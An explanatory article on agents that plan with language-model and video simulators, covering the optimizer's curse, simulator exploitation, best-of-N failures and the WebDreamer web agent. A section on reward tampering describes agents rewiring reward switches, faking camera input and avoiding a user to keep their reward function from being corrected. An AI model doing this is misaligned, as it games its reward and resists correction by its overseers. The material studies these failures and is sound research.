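# Language models and video generators as simulators for agent planning

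## How an agent plans by imagining outcomes

A software agent can choose its next action by predicting the outcome of several options, rating the predicted outcomes, and taking the option rated best. Since 2023, researchers have built agents in which a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) or a video generator makes the predictions. Most papers call the predicting model a world model, which is another term for a simulator.

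*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent asked to buy a computer disk from a shopping site. On the front page, the agent considers three actions: clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics", or typing "Disk" into a text box. A language model describes the page that would probably follow each action. A further call to a language model rates each description by how much closer it brings the agent to completing the task. "Electronics" gets the highest rating, 0.8, so the agent clicks it. When the real next page loads, the agent repeats the process using what is actually on that page.

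Three components do the work before the click. The proposer supplies the options, or candidates. The simulator predicts what follows each candidate, and the scorer rates the prediction. They needn't be three separate models, since one language model can fill all the roles under different prompts. The whole loop runs like this:

1. The agent observes the current state, here the page on the screen.
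2. The proposer supplies a handful of candidates, each a single action or a short sequence of actions.
3. The simulator produces one or more rollouts per candidate. A rollout is one imagined course of events, and the number of steps it covers is the horizon.
4. The scorer rates each rollout. If a candidate has several rollouts, the agent averages their ratings.
5. The agent executes the first action of the best candidate, observes the real result, and returns to step 1.

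Step 5 is replanning, which control engineers know as model predictive control. Without it, the selection rule (score N candidates, execute the top one) goes by the name best-of-N. As a formula, with $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$ and $A_t$ for the set of candidates, the choice is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} \; \mathrm{score}(\mathrm{sim}(o_t, a)).$$

The arg max uses information from the real site only through $o_t$, which the agent observes after the previous click and before the next one. It does not include what really happens after action $a$.

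### Text or frames

A language model used as a simulator returns text, such as the short description of what an action changes on the page in Gu and colleagues' web agent. A video generator returns frames. Given an image of a table and the instruction to pick up a cup, it produces a clip of the cup being lifted.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) counts a video generator as a simulator only if it can accept an action at any moment, update the state of the world, and return the new observation to the agent. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey by Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), adds that a video can be coherent from frame to frame while the world it depicts is inconsistent. Planning requires a consistent world, although viewers mostly notice whether the frames are coherent.

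Both kinds of simulator appeal for two reasons. First, nobody has to build the environment by hand. Older planners relied on the rules of a game, a physics engine, or a predictive model fitted to one system, whereas a model trained on web-scale data already contains a lot of information about how shopping sites and kitchens behave. Second, the agent can simulate irreversible actions without taking them. Gu and colleagues list submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings as actions available on a single retail site. An agent that explores by clicking on the real site can't reliably undo these, just as a robot can't reliably undo a collision.

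For language models, *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) dates the idea to Reasoning via Planning, a method that Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. They prompted one model, LLaMA-33B, both to propose actions and to describe the state that would follow each one. A tree search then mostly explored the imagined branches that scored well. On Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, 20 rounds of search solved all the two-step problems, 88% of the four-step ones and 42% of the six-step ones. When the same model wrote out a plan directly, it solved 17%, 2% and none. Blocksworld is a relatively easy test for this method, though, because the puzzle's rules determined which moves were legal, and part of the score came from comparing the predicted arrangement of blocks with the goal, which leaves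 little room for interpretation.

The early landmark among video simulators is UniSim, which Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) presented in *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators*. UniSim takes a few recent frames plus an action, either a phrase such as "open the drawer" or a motor command, and generates the frames that follow. Its training data mixed robot recordings, human activity videos, rendered scenes and captioned images. UniSim has no built-in goal, so a user can pair it with any separately learned reward function and use the two to plan or to train a policy (a rule that maps observations to actions). Yang and colleagues trained a policy this way for a robot that pushes blocks around a table, and success over 48 tasks rose from 58% to 81%. But they judged success from UniSim's own videos, so the rise could reflect a policy that exploited flaws in the generator rather than one that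 was better at the tasks. More reassuringly, they also ran the policy on a real robot, and it completed tasks such as moving a blue cube to a green circle.

The UniSim paper describes some of the model's weaknesses. Given the instruction "wash hands" in a scene with only a tabletop robot, UniSim might turn the table into a sink. An apple put in a drawer could be gone when the drawer was next opened, if the frames that showed it going in were no longer in the model's short memory.

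### Inaccurate is not the same as exploited

Every learned simulator makes errors, and how much they harm a planner's choices depends on which options they affect. Suppose an agent must choose among ten buttons, the best of which has a true value of 0.6. Simulator A overrates every button by 0.2. Simulator B is exactly right about nine but predicts 0.8 for the tenth, which is worth only 0.1. B has a much lower mean error (0.07 against 0.2), but it leads the agent to pick the bad button, while an agent using A overestimates the best button and still picks it. With B, the agent's overestimation (predicted value minus value obtained) is 0.7, and its regret (value of the best button minus value of the chosen one) is 0.5.

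The agent exploited simulator B, meaning that it chose the action because the simulator was wrong about it. This doesn't require intent. The planner searches for high scores and cannot distinguish a good action from one whose score is raised by an error. Errors that lower scores mostly go unnoticed because the agent doesn't execute those actions. Even when errors are unbiased, the chosen action tends to turn out somewhat worse than predicted, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a simulator is for planning. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* cites evidence that total prediction error in learned simulators correlated only weakly with planning quality, while error on the variables relevant to the decision correlated strongly.

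In a classic demonstration that predates both kinds of simulator, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They then optimized a small controller entirely inside the imitation. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that doesn't work in the real game. In some rollouts it kept the monsters from ever firing, and sometimes it made a fireball vanish as it began to form.

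The same experiments contain a second failure that is easy to confuse with this one. When Ha and Schmidhuber turned the simulator's randomness nearly off, the monsters stopped shooting regardless of what the controller did. The controller scored 2,086 in the simulator but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 of random play. This large overestimate involved hardly any exploitation, because all behaviour scored about equally well in the simulator. The search therefore had nothing to select for, and the controller learned nothing. With the randomness turned up, the simulator became harder than the real game, and the best controller scored 918 in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. Turning it up further made the result worse again, so the amount of randomness has to be tuned.

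*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the distinction formal. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ when the world behaves according to $T$, and let $T'$ be the simulator's version of $T$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

In words, the simulator reverses the true order of two policies. Simulator A above passes this test, but simulator B fails it. The paper then proves that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, a reversed pair always exists unless the simulator's ranking of all policies exactly matches the true ranking, or all policies score the same in the simulator or in reality. The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a given planner will ever encounter it.

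That second point depends on how much the planner searches. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested planners that refine a plan over many iterations. One was the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted scores, and samples again near them. In one case the predicted score kept improving, but the score on execution started to worsen after iteration 11. In seven of thirteen combinations of simulator, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. An agent comparing three buttons searches far less, and it isn't clear how much of the effect carries over.

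The quality of a plan also depends on which actions the agent searches. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, traces the problem to regions the simulator was not trained on. It attributes the same weakness to agents that plan at the moment of decision and to agents that train in imagination beforehand, as Ha and Schmidhuber's did. The relevant property is support, meaning how well the training data cover the actions the planner considers. A proposer that suggests only ordinary actions keeps the planner within the support, but it never offers an unusual action that happens to be right.

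### Which part was wrong

An imagined outcome can mislead the agent because the simulator is wrong, the scorer is wrong, or both. On the shopping site, the simulator may describe a page full of disks when the real page shows printers. Or it may correctly describe a page of disk cleaning kits, and the scorer may give that page full marks. The two errors can also reinforce each other, most plausibly when one language model both simulates and scores. Hao and colleagues, for instance, sampled several answers from the simulator and used the share of the most common one as a measure of confidence, which became one of their rewards. This helps if the model's errors are scattered, but an error it makes consistently gets a high score.

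From the outside, a simulator error can look just like a scorer error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that whenever a faulty simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, some faulty reward function would also misrank them in the real environment. The converse is false because some scoring mistakes don't depend on what happens next. If one reward function rewards pressing the left button and another rewards pressing the right one, regardless of the result, no change to the simulator can reproduce the difference between them. In practice, finding the faulty part requires executing the action and comparing the real outcome with the imagined one, separately from its rating.

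### Judging the future by present standards

In AI safety research, reward tampering means that an agent gains reward by interfering with the process that computes it, rather than by doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small grid world. The agent earns reward for objects it pushes into a goal area, and two switches on the floor set whether diamonds and rocks count as plus or minus one. The user wants diamonds, but the switches initially favour rocks until the agent visits the user, which corrects them. An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive sets both switches to plus one and collects everything.

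One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 2007, is to have the agent rate predicted futures with the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $m$ is the final step, and $\Theta$ stands for the settings of the reward function. A future with altered switches now earns nothing extra, since the altered switches don't do the rating. A complication remains. If the agent takes into account that a changed reward function will change its own later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the present one, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up gathering diamonds.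 Everitt and colleagues derive this second result on the assumptions that the reward function has no direct effect on the environment and that reward depends only on the state.

This is the planning loop again, with a predictive model as the simulator and the present reward function as the scorer. The pseudocode takes the predictive model as an input. The proposal removes an incentive to tamper, but it depends on predictions that the planner can't exploit. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that pushing a rock into a certain corner makes a diamond appear in the goal area. The present reward function will rate that future highly, which is correct for the state it receives. The agent then pushes the rock, and the user gets no diamond even though the agent has tampered with nothing. The proposal doesn't create this dependence, because the standard agent in the same paper also plans with a predictive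 model.

Simulators that return frames pose a further problem that accuracy alone doesn't solve. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that in effect tapes pictures of diamonds over its own camera. A perfect video simulator would predict those frames faithfully, and a scorer that uses only frames would give them a high score. They suggest scoring the agent's internal estimate of the state instead of the raw observation. This works only if the reward function interprets the estimate correctly, and they note that the agent could otherwise game the reward function.

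### The question of scale

A larger simulator trained on more data should cover more situations, and Yang and colleagues expected more training data to help UniSim with unfamiliar scenes. Search would then have fewer errors to find as simulators grow. But growth may remove the conspicuous errors first. A table that turns into a sink is easy to spot, while a scorer or human reader could easily miss one wrong delivery date on a realistic product page. A stronger planner also considers more candidates, and such a page might be among them. The planning loop alone does not determine whether planners exploit larger simulators less or the errors only become harder to notice.

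## Why the best of many imagined outcomes disappoints

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of a chosen action to turn out worse than predicted. It results from choosing the candidate with the best prediction, since a candidate often ranks first partly because the simulator happened to overestimate it by a lot. This happens even when the simulator is unbiased, meaning that its errors about each candidate average to zero over many repetitions. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They had in mind decision analysts, who might estimate the value of several ways to develop an oil field and recommend the one with the highest estimate. An agent that compares imagined outcomes makes the same kind of choice many times per task.

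### A short proof

Let $v_i$ be the true value of candidate $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its predicted value, with $E[\hat v_i] = v_i$. Write $w$ for the candidate with the highest prediction and $b$ for the one with the highest true value. Whatever the errors turn out to be, $\hat v_w \ge \hat v_b$, since otherwise $w$ would not have won. Averaging over the errors gives

$$E[\max_i \hat v_i] = E[\hat v_w] \ge E[\hat v_b] = v_b = \max_i v_i.$$

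So the expected maximum of the predictions is at least the maximum of the true values. Subtracting the winner's average true value gives

$$E[\hat v_w - v_w] \;\ge\; E[v_b - v_w] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is the expected overestimation, and the middle term is the expected regret. An agent with an unbiased simulator therefore overestimates its choice, on average, by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best candidate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives much the same proof that the expected overestimation can't be negative, and *SAFER* states the version with regret for planners that use a learned simulator. The proof requires a fixed list of candidates and a simulator that is unbiased about every one of them, but the errors don't have to be independent or normally distributed.

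If the errors are normal, independent and equally large for every candidate, and the agent knows nothing else about the options, the candidate with the highest prediction is still the best choice, but it is worth less than the agent expects.

### How large the effect is

If every candidate is worth exactly 0.5 and the predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the candidate with the highest prediction is the one with the largest error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate for that candidate as $\sigma m_N$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. That maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winning prediction therefore averages about 0.65, 0.75 or 0.82, but the agent gets 0.5 each time.

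Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, because any difference between their predicted values is then error. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart. Their 2007 correction puts the overestimate at 0.54 standard deviations when the options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which made the effect appear to fade quickly. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second, so even mostly correct choices can lead to considerable disappointment.

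An agent's candidates usually differ in value. Suppose their true values vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the errors, and that both are normally distributed. Then, on average, half of the winner's predicted advantage is real.

| Candidates | Equal values: predicted | Equal values: obtained | Varying values: predicted | Varying values: obtained | Varying values: best available |
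|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

When candidates differ in value, overestimation and regret both grow as more candidates are considered, but the agent still does better with every longer list. A growing gap between prediction and outcome is therefore not by itself a reason to search less.

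The real share of the advantage is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $e$ that of the errors that differ between candidates. If the errors are twice as spread out as the values, only a fifth of the advantage is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this formula on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. The scores came from real test runs rather than imagined ones, but the same arithmetic applies. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured advantage over the other versions held up on questions outside the test set. Across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula's estimate of the real share was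 off by 0.064 on average. It tended to overestimate the share when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because a normal distribution describes such cases poorly.

A single candidate can also disappoint if the agent acts on it only when it looks better than the status quo. Hu and Tang consider proposals that are actually worse than the status quo by one standard deviation of the error. The error averages zero across all such proposals, but 1.53 standard deviations across those that look better than the status quo. An agent that applies this test to a stream of mostly bad ideas will therefore overrate the ones it adopts.

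### When more candidates do harm

So far every candidate has had an error of the same size, but learned simulators usually predict ordinary actions better than strange ones. *Decision System Engineering* describes an auction in which ten bidders estimate the value of the same item, and one estimates it perfectly. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Likewise, an agent with ten equally good actions will almost never choose the one that its simulator predicts perfectly.

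Considering more candidates can make the result worse when the poorly predicted actions are also bad. Suppose the candidates again vary in value, but one in a hundred is an unusual action that is worth only 0.2 and has a prediction error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The simulator's predictions for these actions are still unbiased. The agent obtains about 0.60 with 10 candidates and about 0.63 with 100. With 1,000 it obtains 0.48, slightly less than it would get by picking at random, and with 10,000 it obtains 0.21. This happens because a list of 10 seldom contains an unusual action, while a list of 10,000 contains about a hundred, and the highest predicted value among those is near 1.45, compared with only about 1.04 for the best-looking ordinary action.

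Errors can also do harm when they follow the same distribution for every candidate, if that distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high prediction then nearly always comes from an extreme error and is weak evidence of the action's value. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-N with true values confined to a fixed range. With normal errors, performance kept rising up to 512 candidates, the largest number tested. With errors from the heavier-tailed versions of Student's t distribution, it rose and then fell. Where the size of the error differed between candidates, best-of-N sometimes did worse than random selection. In one failing case the scores still ranked candidates with an accuracy of 0.83, so a scorer can do reasonably well on an ordinary accuracy test and still fail among the highest-scored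 candidates, from which best-of-N chooses.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same rise and fall with real models, though their experiment did not include a simulator. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model (a network trained to rate answers) chose one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On hard reasoning tasks from the BigBench collection, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A larger set of answers contains more that are unlike those the reward model was trained on. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to these atypical answers, which can earn high scores for superficial features such as formatting.

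### Three kinds of error

How much an error harms the choice, and whether more computation helps, depends on what the error attaches to. If the simulator produces several rollouts of each action, the predicted value from rollout $j$ of action $a$ is

$$\hat v_{a,j} = v_a + c + d_a + \varepsilon_{a,j}.$$

Here $c$ is an error shared by all candidates, $d_a$ is a systematic error tied to the action, and $\varepsilon_{a,j}$ is random error that varies between rollouts.

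An error shared by all the candidates doesn't change which one the agent picks, because it raises or lowers every prediction equally. It can still mislead an agent that compares the winner's prediction with a fixed threshold, for example to decide whether to act or ask the user. Smith and Winkler, whose pages Ben-Haim's notes reproduce, show why shared error causes less disappointment, using two equally good options. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks it. If both options have the same error, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and its average error is zero. Near-duplicates in an agent's list, such as ten phrasings of one search query, probably have much the same error too, so the agent is choosing among fewer than ten independent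 predictions.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) reports large errors that seem to be mostly shared across candidate plans. The task was to steer a simulated robot to a series of goals without touching hazards, using a learned simulator trained on logged data. Two planners sampled many action sequences, one improved a plan step by step using the simulator's gradients, and a fourth combined both approaches. With a horizon of 10 steps, every planner overestimated its return by a similar amount (2.05 to 2.19). At horizons of 20 and 30 steps, the overestimates differed by at most 0.24 between planners. Younger attributes the optimism to the value network, which estimates the return after the last imagined step and whose training biased it towards the better outcomes in the data. Such an error raises the estimated returns of good and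 bad plans alike. The evidence is indirect, since it compares averages across planners and not the candidates within one decision. But no planner's overestimate stood out, as it should have if that planner had exploited the simulator much more than the others.

Averaging $m$ independent rollouts reduces the standard deviation of the random error between rollouts by a factor of $\sqrt m$, but leaves the systematic error $d_a$ unchanged. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the systematic errors vary across actions with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the total error is then 0.22 with one rollout per action, 0.14 with four, and 0.11 with sixteen, and it cannot fall below 0.1 however many rollouts are used.

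Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what the agent repeats. Sampling the same simulator again varies only $\varepsilon$. Averaging its results with those of a second simulator trained on different data would also reduce part of $d_a$, provided the two simulators don't make the same mistakes. Language models trained on largely the same web pages may well share mistakes.

### Only two candidates' errors bound the regret

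The proof above concerned averages over many decisions with an unbiased simulator. *SAFER* also gives a bound that holds for each single decision and doesn't need the simulator to be unbiased. Write $e_i = \hat v_i - v_i$ for the error of candidate $i$. Then

$$v_b - v_w = (\hat v_b - \hat v_w) + e_w - e_b \;\le\; e_w - e_b,$$

because the winner's prediction is at least as high as any other, so the term in brackets is zero or negative. The errors at the chosen candidate and the best one bound the regret, however wrong the simulator is about the rest.

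In the earlier ten-button example, simulator A overrates every button by 0.2, so the two errors in the bound cancel and the regret must be zero. Simulator B overrates the chosen button by 0.7 and rates the best one correctly, so the regret is at most 0.7; it was 0.5. *SAFER* then gives a looser bound, $|e_w| + |e_b|$, which is easier to read but doesn't let the errors cancel, so it would allow simulator A a regret of 0.4.

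Two simulator errors matter, one on the candidate the search chooses and one on the candidate that is actually best. Nobody can simply fix them, because the choice depends on the search and the best candidate is unknown. *SAFER* addresses this by adding training data from situations a driving planner is likely to search. It first adds simulated drives that end in collisions or near-misses, labeled by an expert driver, and later adds the planner's own drives. Real execution reveals the error on the chosen candidate, but if the simulator badly underrates the best candidate, the agent may never execute it and so never discover that error.

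### Remedies and what they cost

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, that is, towards what the agent would have expected before it ran the simulator. For normal errors, the corrected value is

$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\hat v_i - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average true value of such candidates. In the example with 100 varying candidates, this turns the winning prediction of 0.85 into 0.68, which is what the agent obtains. If the prior is right and the agent ranks candidates by the corrected values, the curse disappears.

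When all candidates have the same prior and equally large errors, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. It corrects the agent's estimate of the outcome without improving its choice, which is useful mainly if the agent has to decide whether to act at all. When errors differ in size, the order can change because shrinkage pulls poorly predicted candidates further toward the prior. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate value for the winner or low regret.

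As Ben-Haim points out, it is hard to know where to get the prior. An agent that repeats similar tasks can estimate it from its records. When Hu and Tang did this with 16 test questions, the correction reduced the gap between the winners' average measured advantage and the real one from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6. However, estimates from a single run were imprecise, and a web agent on an unfamiliar site has no such records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) relies less on one fixed prior by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, but that variation needs its own prior.

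Another approach is to choose an action using one set of rollouts, discard their scores, and estimate the action's value from new rollouts. The random errors in the new rollouts did not affect the choice, so they average to zero. This method needs no prior, but it removes only the random part of the overestimate. If the simulator is systematically wrong about the chosen action, the new rollouts repeat the error, and the agent needs a different simulator or a real trial.

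Fresh draws also use up rollouts that could have improved the choice. Splitting 16 rollouts per candidate into two halves of eight raises the random error during selection by about 40%. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) describes the same loss for decisions based on a fixed data set. It avoids the loss by calculating the bias from a formula, but the formula requires mathematical knowledge of the objective and the decision rule that an agent querying a language model doesn't have. Rescoring only the winner takes fewer rollouts, but it helps the agent only if there is a fallback when the new score is low. In Hu and Tang's experiments, choosing on one half of the test questions and confirming on the other did not beat keeping the best-scoring version of the instructions over whole runs. Scoring the first and the current instructions on 64 unused questions did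 remove the average bias in measured progress, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

For errors that grow with unfamiliarity, the agent can subtract a penalty from the score of unusual candidates. Yu and colleagues choose the answer that maximizes

$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, $\alpha$ measures how unfamiliar the answer is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To obtain $\alpha$, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network does this poorly on atypical ones, so its error serves as the penalty. Computing it costs about as much again as running the reward model.

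The penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1% at 512 answers. On the BigBench tasks it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, even though the small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. Ignoring the reward model and taking the most familiar answer reached 22.1% on BigBench. The penalty therefore helped there mostly by counteracting a poor reward model, which doesn't show that it can pick out the unusual answers that deserve a high score. Yu and colleagues do prove that the method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting with a linear reward, under conditions they call somewhat strong.

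*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) applies a related idea to planning with a simulator. Its main planner picks action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\hat\pi_b(a)\,\exp(\hat u(a)/\beta),$$

where $\hat\pi_b(a)$ estimates how often the action occurs in the training data and $\hat u(a)$ is its predicted value. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the planner simply takes the highest prediction. As $\beta$ grows, it copies the behaviour in the data. Any setting in between gives up some good but rare actions in exchange for protection from badly predicted ones, and the right trade depends on how wrong the simulator is about rare actions, which the training data can't reveal. A familiarity penalty also does nothing about a mistake that the simulator makes consistently on a common action.

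The simplest remedy is to keep the number of candidates small. In the example with unusual actions, an agent that stops at 100 candidates avoids nearly all the harm. In the example where errors were equally large, an agent that stops there misses the rise from 0.68 to 0.73. The agent can't tell from the predicted scores which situation it is in, because the winning prediction rises with the number of candidates in both. It needs real outcomes to find the peak, just as Yu and colleagues needed the correct answers to find theirs.

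Counting candidates also understates how much a planner searches when it refines its plan, since each round starts from what scored well in the previous one. Younger gave two such planners 128 times as many action sequences per round. On the task with fewer hazards, one planner's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while the other's fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The second planner's share of episodes ending in a violation rose from 18% to 26%, though with 30 episodes per setting that change could be due to chance.

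## WebDreamer: a web agent that imagines the next page

WebDreamer is the agent from the computer-disk example. Gu and colleagues released it in November 2024 and published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Many earlier web agents were reactive, choosing each action from the current page without looking ahead. Others searched by clicking through a site and backing out of dead ends. WebDreamer instead looks ahead by imagining the results of clicks.

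### One decision, step by step

The user's task is to go to the "Data Storage" category and buy the cheapest 512 GB disk. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the task and a screenshot of the front page. It is sampled several times and proposes the three candidate actions already described: clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and searching for "Disk".

Gu and colleagues then instruct the model to filter the list by dropping actions that are very unlikely to help, rather than by picking the best one. The model must keep at least one action. If one is clearly the best, it may keep only that one, and then the simulator doesn't affect the choice.

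Next, the simulator describes how each remaining action would change the page. For "Electronics", it predicts three subcategories, including "Computers & Accessories". For "Office Products", it predicts office electronics, school supplies and furniture. For the search, it predicts a list of products with prices. The example uses a horizon of two steps, so the model also simulates a second action on each predicted page. After "Electronics", it simulates clicking "Computers & Accessories", which leads to a page offering "Data Storage". After "Office Products", it simulates clicking "Office Electronics", which leads to a menu with printers.

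GPT-4o then rates each rollout 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if the agent is on the right track, and 0 otherwise. Each candidate's score is the average over several rollouts, each rated several times. "Electronics" gets 0.8, and the other two candidates get 0.4 and 0.1. The agent clicks "Electronics" and replans from the real page. It stops when the model issues a stop action, when it reaches the step limit, or when it has repeated an action more than three times.

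A score of 0.8 is too high by the scale's definitions. The agent cannot have bought a disk within two clicks of the front page, so no rollout should score above 0.5, yet an average of 0.8 requires at least 60% of the ratings to be 1. Unless the scores are only illustrative, the scorer rated promising pages as finished tasks. Any such error did no harm here, because "Electronics" was a sensible click.

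To guard against simulator errors, the scorer's instructions include a warning that the predicted changes may be false and that unreasonable ones probably mean failure. This could catch an absurd predicted page, but it offers little protection against a wrong one that looks normal.

### Results with models of 2024 and 2025

Gu and colleagues used three benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 233 human-checked tasks on self-hosted versions of a classifieds site, a shop and the forum Reddit. Online-Mind2Web uses live websites, and they ran 100 of its 300 tasks and scored the results with an automatic judge that agrees with people 85% of the time. Mind2Web-Live has 104 tasks on live sites, and a task counts as solved only if the agent completes every required intermediate step. The table gives success rates in percent.

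| Agent | Simulator | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | none | 17.6 | 26 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | none, real clicks | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer | GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0 | 31 | 18.3 |
| WebDreamer | Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35 | 24.0 |

With GPT-4o as simulator, WebDreamer solved 14 more tasks than the reactive agent on VisualWebArena, 11 more on Online-Mind2Web and 5 more on Mind2Web-Live. These counts are small, and the 11-point gap on Online-Mind2Web has a standard error of about 6.5 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The fact that the gain appeared on all three benchmarks is more convincing than the size of any one gain.

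Tree search tries actions on the site itself, so it compares real outcomes and can't be misled by simulator errors. To return to an earlier page, it resets the site and replays the clicks that led there, which is possible on a self-hosted copy but not on a live shop. It solved six more tasks than WebDreamer, but simulator errors may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also search differently. Tree search was also much slower, taking 749 to 972 seconds per task depending on the site, compared with 179 to 234 for WebDreamer and 68 to 88 for the reactive agent.

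### What simulation, filtering and depth contributed

Comparing candidates might help even without simulation, so Gu and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the candidate actions directly. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, this version succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.1% for the reactive agent and 29.8% for the full WebDreamer. Most of the gain therefore depended on the simulation step. That step may have helped because its predictions were accurate, or because it gave the scorer more text to reason from. Experiments that replace the content of the predictions would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

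Removing the filter lowered success from 29.8% to 27.2%. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to steps where the right action is obvious. At these steps, the filter leaves few alternatives. Without it, the agent simulates every candidate and can choose a poor one because the simulator mispredicted its outcome. This fits the earlier finding that extra candidates do harm when they are both bad and badly predicted. The filter runs before the simulator, so simulator errors can't affect it.

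The evidence for the filter is weak, though. The two percentages correspond to 34 and 31 of 114 tasks. In the paper's site-by-site results, WebDreamer with GPT-4o solved 26.3% of the shopping tasks, or 30 of 114. Two measurements of what seems to be the same agent (34 and 30) therefore differ by more than the filter's apparent effect of three tasks.

The main results all use a horizon of one step. On the 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, WebDreamer solved 37 with that horizon and 32 with a horizon of either two or three. A difference of five tasks could easily be chance, but Gu and colleagues also found a cause in the rollouts. When the model generated a second or third action, it tended to pick one that would help complete the task, even if the predicted page didn't offer it.

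The agent might imagine clicking "Office Products" and predict a page with office electronics, school supplies and furniture. Its next imagined action might be a click on "Data Storage", which isn't on that page. The simulator then describes a page full of disks, so the wrong first click looks as good as the right one. Longer rollouts were harder to tell apart because they all looked somewhat correct, and prediction errors also accumulated. The scores then do little to help the agent choose between actions, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's game with its randomness nearly off.

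### Dreamer-7B, a small trained simulator

Querying GPT-4o about every candidate is slow and expensive, so Gu and colleagues also trained a small simulator, Dreamer-7B. To collect training data, a program visited pages listed in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and performed random clicks, hovers, text entries and menu selections, taking a screenshot before and after each one. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model, then described what had changed. This produced 3.1 million examples, 84% of them clicks. The researchers used them to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL to write the description from only the first screenshot and the action.

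Dreamer-7B beat the untrained 7B model by four to five points on every benchmark. It also beat the 72B model that generated its training data, by about one point on VisualWebArena and by four to six on the live sites. It probably outperformed the larger model because the 72B model was given the page after the click when it generated the descriptions, but had to predict that page when it served as the simulator.

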